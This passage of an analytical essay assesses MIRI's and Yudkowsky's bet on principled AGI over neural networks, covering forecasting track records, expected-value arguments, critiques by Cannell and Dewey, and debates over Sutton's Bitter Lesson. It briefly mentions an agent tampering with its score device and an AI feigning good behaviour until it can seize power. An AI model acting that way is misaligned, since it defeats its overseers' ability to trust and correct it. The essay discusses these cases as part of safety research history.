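Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky about almost anything in the next few years, and they had trouble finding a question on which their predictions clearly differed. The blogger Jotto was harsher in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), arguing that anyone claiming credit as a forecaster should publish predictions in advance, word them so that people can agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out a fluke. By that standard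 Yudkowsky has no track record from 2008, good or bad. One commenter complained that Jotto had then promoted Garfinkel's post, whose examples fail the same test. Jotto replied that if someone boasts of being right, it is fair to mention where he seems to have been wrong. That is fair, but critics who use loose evidence against Yudkowsky have to let his defenders use it too.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

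Yudkowsky admitted his mistake most plainly in 2023, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*#368*). He said he used to tell people that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes. He also credited Gwern with having seen it more clearly. Gwern attributed this to following the research on deep learning much more closely and keeping a list of cases where larger networks did better.

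Strictly speaking, his prediction had not failed, since GPT-4 was not AGI, but to his credit he didn't use this as an excuse. He added that he was trying not to repeat the mistake, and that GPT-5 might be more clearly a general intelligence.

The admission is about transformers, which did not exist in 2008, so it can't establish what he expected then, but it shows that he underestimated neural networks more than once. The two errors aren't independent, because both probably came from the belief that a system nobody understands would soon reach its limits. But by the time he misjudged transformers, he had seen AlexNet and the Go programs, and could no longer say that neural networks had achieved little. The later error is therefore harder to attribute to bad luck, and it makes it somewhat more believable that he privately gave neural networks very low odds in 2008.

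### The forecasters nobody remembers

Correct forecasts deserve the same scrutiny, because they may have been lucky. Gwern wrote in 2023 that everyone except Shane Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been wrong about important things. People remember Legg's forecast because AI took off at about the time he expected. If twenty people each pick a year at random from the next fifty, and anyone within two years of the truth counts as right, each has a 10 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least one of them will seem to have foreseen the date is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent.

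Others made forecasts like Legg's and failed. In the 1990s Hugo de Garis, working in Kyoto, planned to use special fast hardware to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, but never built it. Henry Markram, who led a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue, said in 2009 that an artificial human brain was possible within ten years. Like Legg, both men combined networks with growing computing power. Nobody has a complete list of such forecasts, so the fraction that came true is unknown.

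Selection can also make forecasters look worse than they are. A LessWrong reader, discussing the failed AI predictions of the 1960s, pointed out that cautious predictions don't become famous, so any collection of well-known predictions will contain too many overconfident ones. Similarly, critics study Yudkowsky's old essays because he became well known for bold claims, and few people would look as closely at the early opinions of a cautious professor.

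In 2021 Yudkowsky credited two others with bold and correct predictions: Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, for expecting deep learning to work, and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, for expecting larger language models to keep improving. All three helped bring about what they predicted. Their years of work are a sign of conviction, but their success also depended on their skill as builders. People also know their early opinions partly because their companies succeeded.

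A rough calculation shows how much credit a correct forecast deserves. Suppose one forecaster in twenty has real insight and a 50 percent chance of naming about the right date, while the others have a 10 percent chance. A correct date should then raise your estimate that a forecaster has insight from 5 percent to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.095), or about 21 percent, so luck is still the more likely explanation. Legg deserves a little more credit than this because he also expected faster computers and models that learned from data to matter, which he could not have learned from a lucky guess at the year. But only part of his reasoning was right. By Gwern's account, about half of it was enthusiasm for new discoveries about the brain, and most of DeepMind's later brain-inspired research has since been forgotten or abandoned.

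## Whether it was a good research bet at long odds

Someone who thought principled AGI unlikely could still have been right to work on it. A small team may make much more difference on an unlikely route that nobody else is preparing for than on one where thousands of people are already working.

### An illustrative calculation

A careful forecaster in 2008 could have defended a 20 percent chance that principled AGI would come first and a 40 percent chance that learning with compute would. Suppose a small team's work on a theory of safe AGI would raise the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points if principled AGI came first, and do nothing otherwise. If the same team studied neural networks instead, it would add 1 point if learning with compute came first. The expected gain is then 0.20 × 5 = 1 point from theory and 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 points from neural networks, so theory is the better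 choice even though principled AGI is half as likely to come first.

In general, write p for the probability of a route and a for the points the team adds on it. Theory wins as long as

a(theory) / a(networks) > p(networks) / p(theory).

With these probabilities the right-hand side is 2, so theory wins while it does more than twice as much good on its own route as the alternative does on the other. Fairly small changes reverse the result:

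| Change to the example | Theory | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Studying networks adds 3 points, not 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Theory adds 1.5 points, not 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probabilities of 5% and 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of 5% and 75%, and studying networks adds only 0.3 points because others already do it | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Probabilities of 5% and 75%, and theory also adds 0.7 points if networks come first | 0.78 | 0.75 |

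The 5 and the 1 are harder to defend than the probabilities. People who design AGI from a theory they understand might get much of the safety right without outside help, in which case 5 is too high. The makers of opaque networks need help more, but a small team may not be able to give it. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, thought it mostly couldn't. Soares wrote in MIRI's 2018 research update that even major progress in making existing systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align with the goals its makers intend. Anyone who thinks studying networks has practically no value will choose theory at almost any odds. So MIRI and its critics could have agreed about which kind of AGI was coming and still disagreed about what to work on.

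Being the only team working on theory is a reason to continue only if other people are covering the alternatives. In 2008 the safety of neural networks was also neglected, with hardly anyone working on it. By 2018 Soares could list safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley. One team specialising in theory therefore became easier to justify over the same period that principled AGI became less likely.

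### A theory for any kind of AGI

The institute's main defence was that its theory would be useful whatever kind of AGI arrived. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out to study problems faced by "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". They chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for safety in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. They admitted that such early work might prove irrelevant, but thought it much riskier to make no preparations.

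Soares, by then the director of MIRI, explained the method in July 2015. There were no smarter-than-human machines to experiment on, so the researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve if the problem were far easier. One example assumed a computer the size of Jupiter and the simple goal of filling the universe with diamond. A brute-force agent like AIXI can learn to get a high score, but it doesn't examine the programs it uses to predict its observations. If it can reach the device that reports the score, it will probably tamper with the device. To make real diamond, an agent would have to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep pursuing the same goal after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power.

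Soares's favourite precedent was Claude Shannon's work on chess, and he hoped to do the same for AGI. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, and moves in chess don't. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer could carry this out, but later programmers needed the idea of searching a tree of moves, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

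The success of deep learning doesn't refute this argument. Soares counted vision and language among the problems people already knew how to solve by brute force, and he described deep learning as a powerful way to make solving them practical. He expected that kind of progress to continue without his theory, but he claimed that safety needed the theory as well.

The research also produced results, including logical induction, which the institute's researchers published in 2016. It is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically from what you know, so it cannot describe someone who hasn't yet worked out whether a large number is prime. Any real AI has to reason under this kind of uncertainty, so the problem is as general as Soares and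 Fallenstein wanted. But Soares conceded in 2018 that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction. He valued it for what he called "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense.

The defence also has to cover a riskier plan. In 2026 a reader of Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a history of AI alignment, objected that it left out the institute's long-held intention to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself with a small team. Theory that anyone can use would be useful whoever built AGI, but this plan required the institute to build it first. If principled AGI had a 20 percent chance of working, and this team then had a 2 percent chance of being the one to build it, the plan would have a 0.4 percent chance of success. That could still be worth trying if the result were good enough, but it is a much worse bet than the theory alone.

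### Cannell and Dewey

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, expected AGI to resemble the brain. Looking back, he said he had always given the institute a very small chance of success but thought its work was a reasonable bet for at least one team, in case the believers in neural networks were wrong. He agreed that the institute had deliberately chosen research general enough to suit any route to AGI. But he thought it had missed an opportunity to study neural networks and how human brains come to care about other people.

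He said this after deep learning had succeeded, but he had put similar criticisms to Soares in 2015, in the comments on the post about the method. He suggested testing safety long before AI became superhuman, for example on a population of a hundred childlike AGIs, and building further on the designs that behaved best. He also thought that assuming unlimited computing power could make a problem look harder than it was. Another reader agreed and applied this to the diamond puzzle, arguing that a real system has limited computing power, so it must keep several models of the world at different levels of detail and switch between them. Anyone building AGI would have to make that work, so ordinary AI researchers would probably solve this part of the puzzle without the institute.

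Soares answered that programmers in the 1970s could also have said that reasoning under uncertainty was too messy for theory, and that Judea Pearl proved that view wrong. He then asked Cannell to imagine asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world, and whether the programmer would explain the algorithm or admit that "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell expected neural networks, but he also expected their makers to know in detail what the circuits were doing. So far the second answer, which Soares gave as the alternative to his own view, has been closer to the truth. Cannell was right that the systems would be neural networks but too optimistic about how well people would understand them.

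Another commenter pointed out a weakness in Cannell's proposal to test early systems, which is that an AI that wanted power could behave well until it was strong enough to take it. Testing would still have taught researchers a good deal about failures that involved less deception, and it would have required them to work with networks.

The most careful outside assessment came from Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, one of the institute's funders. He and his colleagues spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for the institute's theory, but found none that persuaded them. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Dewey gave a mature version of the theory about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He had found no case of anyone using a complete theoretical description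 of this kind to fix a real AI system. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic, including the seven professors and one graduate student who had reviewed some of the papers.

He then halved his estimate to 10 percent, because the theory might be unnecessary if an AI could learn to reason from human examples and feedback. That approach suited the methods already in use. He guessed the direction of the field well, since developers now train language models on human writing and on people's judgments of their answers. We don't yet know whether such training is enough to make a much more powerful system safe.

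Even at 10 percent, Dewey wanted somebody to fund the theory, because other funders were likely to neglect it and, if the work stopped, nobody would find out whether it was more important than it looked. He thought the institute was about the right size for this purpose and was unsure whether it should grow. His case for a long-odds bet supports a small, continuing project much better than a large one.

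Soares replied that researchers often need basic theory to know which formal tools suit a problem, and that seemingly small mistakes early in a design can make the finished system extremely hard to align. For example, the designers of the C programming language decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and this was still causing security holes decades later. The example supports thinking about safety early, but whether it supports the institute's kind of theory is less clear, because C's designers could have avoided the problem with an ordinary engineering choice.

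### The price of a hedge

Hedging would have meant putting a minority of the effort into neural networks in case they turned out to be the right route. The early benefit would have been small, because in 2008 there were no large models to study, and what a researcher learned from a network that read digits might not have carried over to GPT-4. But most of the institute's research came later. It began to focus on agent foundations, the theory described above, only in 2013 (Malo Bourgon, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, 2024), a year after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. The state of the evidence in 2008 can excuse Yudkowsky's early writing, but not how the institute spent its research money five or ten years later.

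The hedge would have been cheap. Soares (2015) reported that the institute's summer fundraiser had brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, its largest total until then. A neural-network researcher with a few graphics cards might have cost $150,000 a year, a little under a quarter of that sum. Staffing would have been harder, because the research team had only three members in July 2015, and someone good at mathematical logic isn't necessarily good at training networks. The cheapest hedge was to pay someone to follow the results closely, as Gwern did without pay. That might not have produced any safety research, but the institute could have learned sooner that its main bet was getting worse.

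Working on networks could even have done more harm than good. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a sequel to his history, argues that alignment researchers who worked with mainstream AI methods played a major part in making AI more capable, and helped the three leading companies race towards AGI in the name of safety. If that is right, it is a serious objection to joining a company that builds networks, but it applies much less to one or two people at a small nonprofit studying networks that others had already trained.

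The institute hedged a little, though theory remained its larger commitment. By 2016 it had a second research agenda, on machine learning, and in 2020 one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, published a comparison of eleven proposals for making advanced machine learning systems safe.

The case for a bigger change was already good by 2016, when deep learning had taken over image recognition and DeepMind's program had beaten one of the world's best Go players. Suppose a forecaster had by then moved to 5 percent for principled AGI and 75 percent for learning with compute. In the example, theory would then have to be about two-thirds as useful as direct work on networks if networks came first. The argument now depended almost entirely on the claim that the theory applied to any AGI, which had been a bonus in 2008.

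MIRI (2017) announced that its view of the strategic landscape had changed and that it was starting new lines of research alongside agent foundations. In its 2018 update, it described one of them as a search for entirely new foundations for optimisation, to replace the gradient descent that trains neural networks. The new methods were meant to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent and much easier to understand and align, though not necessarily as fast or as easy to use. This was, surprisingly, a second bet on principles, made when the odds were clearly worse. Even if it had succeeded, companies competing to build AGI would have needed a reason to adopt a method that might be slower than the one they had. MIRI acknowledged in the same update that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the research's value would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems.

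### How the institute judged its research

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) compared MIRI's forecasts of its own progress with what had happened. For 2016, MIRI had expected significant progress on how an AI could learn human values and tolerate its programmers' errors, and little on how a reasoner can trust one more intelligent than itself, but the opposite happened. MIRI had since merged these topics into one category, and it warned readers that this made its forecasts look better than they had been. Its failure to predict which of its own projects would advance within a year is a reason for it to be modest about which will matter in twenty years.

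Soares was still hopeful in the 2018 update. He wrote that none of the researchers expected the new work to stall soon, and that some hoped it would offer a way to approach all the basic problems of alignment. The institute also decided to keep most of its results private, partly because a better theory of intelligence might help others build dangerous AI faster. It recognised that this would make outside criticism harder to get, which a project with so few practical tests badly needed.

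Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They were also moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. One option he considered was housing a more diverse set of projects, roughly the hedge critics had wanted. The institute spent a little over $7.4 million that year, and $4.38 million of its funding came from Open Philanthropy.

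That verdict covers the research begun in 2017. Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale, and Soares thought some of the failed project's ideas might be worth rescuing. A bet with a 10 percent chance of success fails nine times out of ten, so the failure alone is poor evidence that the bet was a mistake. The lack of a clear explanation is more worrying, because people should at least learn why a long-odds research project failed.

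In January 2024 Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and they now found it more plausible that building AGI capable of destroying the world would take few or no further advances in algorithms. Governments and the public had also been more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. One staff member dissented, arguing that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage and that it should do more experimental work.

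In December, MIRI (2024) went further and concluded that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI (2025) said that technical research had been its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, and that it now sought an international halt to the race to superintelligence. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. Donors continued to fund MIRI, and its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $3.4 million from the fundraiser, including matching funds, and further donations that helped to roughly triple its reserves.

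In its last verdict, the institute judged the whole field more harshly than Cannell had judged the institute. If research on neural networks was also far too slow, moving three researchers to it in 2013 would probably not have changed the outcome. But the institute reached this conclusion while it still believed most other researchers were avoiding the hard part of the problem. Someone with more faith in learning from human feedback, such as Dewey, would value the work the institute passed up more highly.

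## What the bitter lesson says about research taste

MIRI twice chose methods that people could understand over neural networks, first with its theory of agents and then with its search for a replacement for gradient descent. Critics of such choices say they show poor research taste, meaning a poor ability to predict which research directions will succeed. They often cite a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

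### Sutton's four cases

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use ever more computation win in the long run, "by a large margin". Moravec had said much the same in 1976, but Sutton also explained why researchers kept making the opposite choice. Computers don't improve much during the few years a project lasts, so the surest way to get a better result is to build in what people know about the task. Doing this is also satisfying. Over a longer period, computers improve enormously, and a simpler program overtakes the one with built-in knowledge.

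Short-run comparisons can be misleading. Suppose a program full of expert knowledge starts 30 points ahead of a general one. Computers double in speed every eighteen months, and each doubling adds 2 points to the expert program's score and 5 to the general one's. A researcher who compares them every three years will find the expert program ahead by 24, 18, 12 and then 6 points, before the two draw level at fifteen years.

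Sutton's first example was chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching deeply. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, and Sutton thought all of it proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched on a large scale and learned by playing themselves. In computer vision, researchers had designed detectors for edges, simple solid shapes and distinctive points in an image, and neural networks made these unnecessary.

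His other example was a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some teams used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states that each make some sounds more likely than others. The most successful entry, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, searched a large network of possible sentences, using pronunciations and grammar that its builders had put in by hand. Purely statistical systems took over in the 1980s. Sutton simplified this history a little when he wrote that the statistical methods won.

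The dates matter for anyone who wants to use the essay against people in 2008.

| Field | Situation in December 2008 | When the general method clearly won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov | 1997 |
| Speech | Statistical systems had long replaced hand-written rules | 1980s |
| Go | Programs using random games beat the older programs, but needed a large head start against professionals | 2016 |
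| Vision | Hand-designed features still beat neural networks on photographs | 2012 |

Chess and speech therefore supported Sutton's argument in 2008, Go supported it in part, and vision counted against it. Google's translation system and TD-Gammon were also evidence for it at the time. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of 1992, learned mostly by playing itself and came close to the best human players, but researchers who tried the same approach on chess and Go in the 1990s got much weaker programs.

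Sutton also chose his examples knowing how they had ended. If general methods had won in only ten fields out of twenty, he could still have found four good examples. So it is fair to criticise someone in 2008 for being sure that hand-written knowledge would win, but much less fair to criticise them for doubting that neural networks would, since neural networks were losing in vision, their most natural subject.

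### Does a theory of intelligence count as built-in knowledge?

Yudkowsky largely agreed with Sutton about hand-written knowledge. He thought Lenat's database was hopeless and wanted an AI that started with less information than a child. Sutton wanted people to build in only "meta-methods" for discovering how the world works, and a general theory of reasoning is a theory of such methods. Bayes's rule, for example, contains no facts about chess or cats. Sutton's best-known contribution, temporal difference learning, is the rule for correcting predictions that Legg relied on in 2009. Sutton proved in 1988 that it leads to the right predictions in simple cases.

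Sutton's criticism applies better to Yudkowsky's 2002 paper. Its design had separate levels for senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, which is close to what Sutton called building in "how we think we think". Sutton believed that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them.

AIXI contains no knowledge of any task, yet it has led to no powerful system. There are 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so an agent that tries them all needs twice the computing power to consider programs one bit longer. Chess programs went from beginner to world champion with a ten-million-fold increase in search. The same increase would let this agent consider programs about 23 bits longer, or roughly three letters of text. Scaled-down versions of AIXI do better by considering only certain kinds of program, but the example shows that a general method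 also has to turn extra computing into better results at a reasonable rate.

The bitter lesson conflicts most with principled AGI over how much of the system people should understand. Sutton wanted learning methods, rather than people, to find good approximations to the world. That makes what the system has learned hard to check, but Yudkowsky wanted to be sure that an AGI's goals would last.

But Sutton was writing about which methods perform best, and Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting an understandable design was safety. Rejecting a method because nobody can inspect how it works isn't a mistake just because others build more capable systems with it. Sutton's argument does undermine any plan that depends on finishing the understandable system first.

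### The human work that remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. Yudkowsky had used Brooks's robots as a cautionary example in 2008, and Brooks was critical of hand-written logic. He mainly objected that deep learning still needs a great deal of human ingenuity, and that Sutton had overlooked this because people now apply that ingenuity in different places.

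One such place is the design of the network. A convolutional network applies the same feature detector all over an image, because its designers know that an object can appear anywhere. Suppose a detector has 25 weights, one for each pixel in a 5 × 5 patch. It fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions on an image of 28 × 28 pixels. A network that learned a separate detector for each position would need 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights, and enough examples to train them all.

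Brooks was right about 2019, but later results on this example give more support to Sutton's view. In 2020 researchers at Google cut pictures into patches and gave them to a transformer, which had almost none of this knowledge built in. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when they trained it on 1.3 million pictures, but better when they trained it on 300 million.

Brooks also pointed to the training data. A network had mistaken a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Fixing this with millions more labelled pictures, he argued, puts human knowledge into the labels, which is no different in principle from writing it into the program. This objection only partly applies to language models, because they learn from unlabelled text. But people still choose and clean that text, and that work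 turns out to matter a lot.

His remaining objections were that networks needed billions of examples where a person might need a handful, that only very large companies could pay for the training, and that chips were improving more slowly. He concluded that this was "not a sustainable model" for further progress. He was right about who could pay, but those companies kept paying and the systems kept improving. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

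Brooks also worried about electricity use, since a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts and a brain uses only 20. A reader answered that people need about 10,000 hours to master a skill. At 20 watts, that takes 200 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 2,500-watt computer uses in 80 hours. Brooks replied that children pick up many concepts in seconds, while a network may need millions of examples.

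None of this contradicts Sutton as much as Brooks thought. Sutton wanted researchers to apply their ingenuity to methods that keep improving as computers do, and the transformer is a good example of that. Another of Brooks's readers thought both men were right and that the best systems would always combine built-in knowledge with brute force. The knowledge people build in has since become more general. One design now handles text, pictures and sound, whereas Brooks expected each problem to need its own design.

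### How long the long run is

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen had a more practical complaint. Sutton wrote that general methods "ultimately" win, but a researcher choosing a project needs to know whether that means five years or a hundred.

Nielsen looked more closely at Deep Blue and described it as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, because its makers had given it detailed rules about how much a rook is worth on a particular file. Under one rule, a pawn that might soon capture an enemy pawn only partly blocks its own rook, so the rook gets about half the value of an open file. That rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov in 1997. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules of the game alone and played far better, as Sutton would predict. Nielsen guessed, without offering evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep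 Blue in 1997.

The arithmetic supports him. AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using about 5,000 Google chips to play the practice games. Each chip could do 92 trillion simple operations a second. ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, could do a little over a trillion. It would have needed more than 300 years to do as many operations, or more than 30 if Google's chips were busy only a tenth of the time. A chess programmer who followed Sutton's advice in the 1990s would have kept losing tournaments, despite being right about the future of chess.

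Nielsen also named fields where human understanding still had the advantage. In some problems of particle physics, deep learning is close to hopeless unless researchers build in the symmetries of the equations. Better algorithms have done far more for factoring large numbers than faster chips have. Engineers program pocket calculators directly instead of training a network to do arithmetic. Sutton could reply that he was writing about AI, but Nielsen thought that reply came close to defining AI as whatever people have failed to program by hand.

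Protein structure prediction shows how hard it is to settle, at any one moment, whether researchers should build in domain knowledge. In 2020 DeepMind predicted the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold 2, a network with the geometry of rotation built in. It was a leading example of a successful hybrid of learning and built-in knowledge. Four years later the designers of AlphaFold 3 dropped most of that geometry and got better results on a wider range of molecules.

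### Sutton on language models

In an interview for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argued that large language models are a dead end. Many people see them as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, since their makers built in very little about grammar or the world and used an immense amount of computing, but Sutton disagrees. As his host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarised his argument, these models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will make up for the lack of a design that learns continually from its own experience.

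Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) adds that Sutton objected to language models' dependence on human writing, a supply that doesn't grow with computing power. On this view, training on human text is another way of giving a system what people have already discovered. Patel answered that imitating people and learning from reward work well together. A model that has first learned from text can sometimes solve problems that an untrained model would never solve by trial and error, and those successes can then be rewarded.

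So far, the evidence favors Patel. Developers now train models by reward on top of what they have learned from text, and the most capable general systems are still language models. Sutton may yet be right that learning on the job needs a new design. But even now, he and most admirers of *The Bitter Lesson* can't agree whether language models are an example of it, so nobody could have used it in 2008 to pick the winning method. At most, researchers could have learned from it to be wary of hand-built knowledge.

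### Ideas, data and experiments

Sutton attributed AI's progress mainly to the falling cost of computation. Since 2019, better methods have contributed at least as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth as much computing each year as the year before. Over three years, the gain is about 216-fold. Moore's Law, usually given as a doubling every eighteen months, is a gain of only 1.6 times a year.

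To compare models that had taken different tests, they put models and tests on one scale. The expected score of a model with ability C on a test of difficulty D is

σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and α depends on how widely the difficulty of the test's questions varies. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, so if α is 2, a test on which this year's best model scores 50 percent should give next year's about 75. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. It reduces ability to a single number, which they admit is a simplification, and better training data will look like a better algorithm if an estimate takes account only of computing and results.

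Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in ability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. That could still be an enormous amount of computing, since 10²⁶ operations is about 300 times what GPT-3 took.

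Some of the gains came from reinforcement learning after the training on text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' method, and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the later model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning is one of the general methods Sutton recommends, so he would hardly see this as evidence against his argument.

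Better data made a large contribution too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better text gave the same results with a twelfth of the computing, and better model recipes with a little over a quarter. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, much less than sixfold.

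The two estimates may not conflict. Patel and Han's largest models took 10¹⁹ operations to train, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and many ideas help only large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a network design that saves a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and three-quarters at 10²⁵. The transformer is a real example. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over the networks it replaced, which read text one word at a time, grows with model size. Patel and Han themselves think better models were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

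Few of these ideas came from a theory of intelligence. People learned which text to keep largely by training models on it and measuring the results. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that most large models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Theory has also helped. The same year, Greg Yang and colleagues used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to work out how to tune a small model so that the same settings suit a large one, which saves a lot of trial and error. But their theory is about how networks train, and doesn't explain what a trained network has learned.

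If ideas come from experiments, finding them takes computing as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

Ten times as much labour with the same computers gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. Ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. The exponents are assumptions, but the post's main conclusion, about a current dispute, doesn't depend on this exact equation. By Tadepalli's account, the independent evaluator METR attributed 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI doing some of the work. Tadepalli thinks the share falls below half once we count the extra computing power the company would have bought for its faster researchers. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most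 of the evidence that METR identifies as most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The insight-driven view was right that AI needed many new ideas, and AI still needs them. But most of its supporters in 2008 did not expect people to find those ideas by running thousands of experiments on expensive computers. Legg came closest to expecting this when he argued that faster machines make algorithms easier to discover.

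### Rules of thumb, and where they fail

The most useful rule to take from Sutton is to judge a method more by how its results change with more data and computing than by how good they are today. In 2008 this rule would have favoured neural networks for speech, but also Google's tables of word sequences, which could never have held a conversation. A curve of results against data or computing shows only how a method improves on whatever the researchers measured, and the curve can be wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published curves from which developers concluded that extra computing should go mostly into larger models. DeepMind's experiments in 2022 corrected this. Its Chinchilla model had a quarter of the weights of its earlier Gopher model, was trained on more than four times as much text, and performed better with about the same amount of computing.

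Researchers tend to trust elegance too much. Support vector machines had more beautiful mathematics than neural networks and still lost to them. Nielsen thinks people easily confuse a problem they would enjoy understanding with a problem that is best solved by understanding it, which plausibly explains why principled AGI attracted clever people. But distrusting elegance can also mislead. In 2006, someone who distrusted it would have kept adding hand-written patterns to Go programs and ignored a short formula for choosing which moves to try, though programs using that formula soon beat the hand-written ones. Simplicity is a better sign when it means a method has few parts that faster computers will make obsolete than when it means people can prove theorems about the method.

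People can also guard against explaining away bad news by writing down beforehand what would change their minds. Yudkowsky could have written in 2008 that he would double his probability for neural networks if one won a major image-recognition contest. AlexNet would have met that condition in 2012, just before his institute started its main research programme. But it is hard to choose the right condition and deadline. A researcher who had promised in 2003 to abandon neural networks unless they beat support vector machines at recognising photographs within five years would have left the field in 2008, four years before AlexNet.

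Hedging is good advice for a field but sometimes bad advice for a single laboratory. Nielsen quotes Gwern on OpenAI, which around 2020 was betting heavily on simple methods and very large models. OpenAI had far less money and fewer researchers than DeepMind, so it could not have won by spreading its effort the same way, and if the bet had failed it would have been an also-ran anyway. Had it divided the computing for GPT-3 among ten different ideas, each would have got 3 × 10²² operations, and probably none would have shown what GPT-3 showed. MIRI could have made a similar argument for concentrating on theory, but OpenAI could see from GPT-2 that its approach was improving, and MIRI had no comparable evidence.

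### Measuring research taste

Researchers have recently begun to test research taste directly, mostly in AI systems. *TastyBench*, one such attempt, separates strategic taste (choosing a good problem) from tactical taste (designing and interpreting experiments). The bet on principled AGI was a matter of strategic taste, which is much harder to measure than tactical taste.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the tactical kind of research taste. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as selecting training text or making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them. The model being tested describes an experiment, another AI agent codes and runs it and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip, or after 120 hours in all. Because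 every model works with the same coding agent, differences in the results should come mainly from the choice of experiments.

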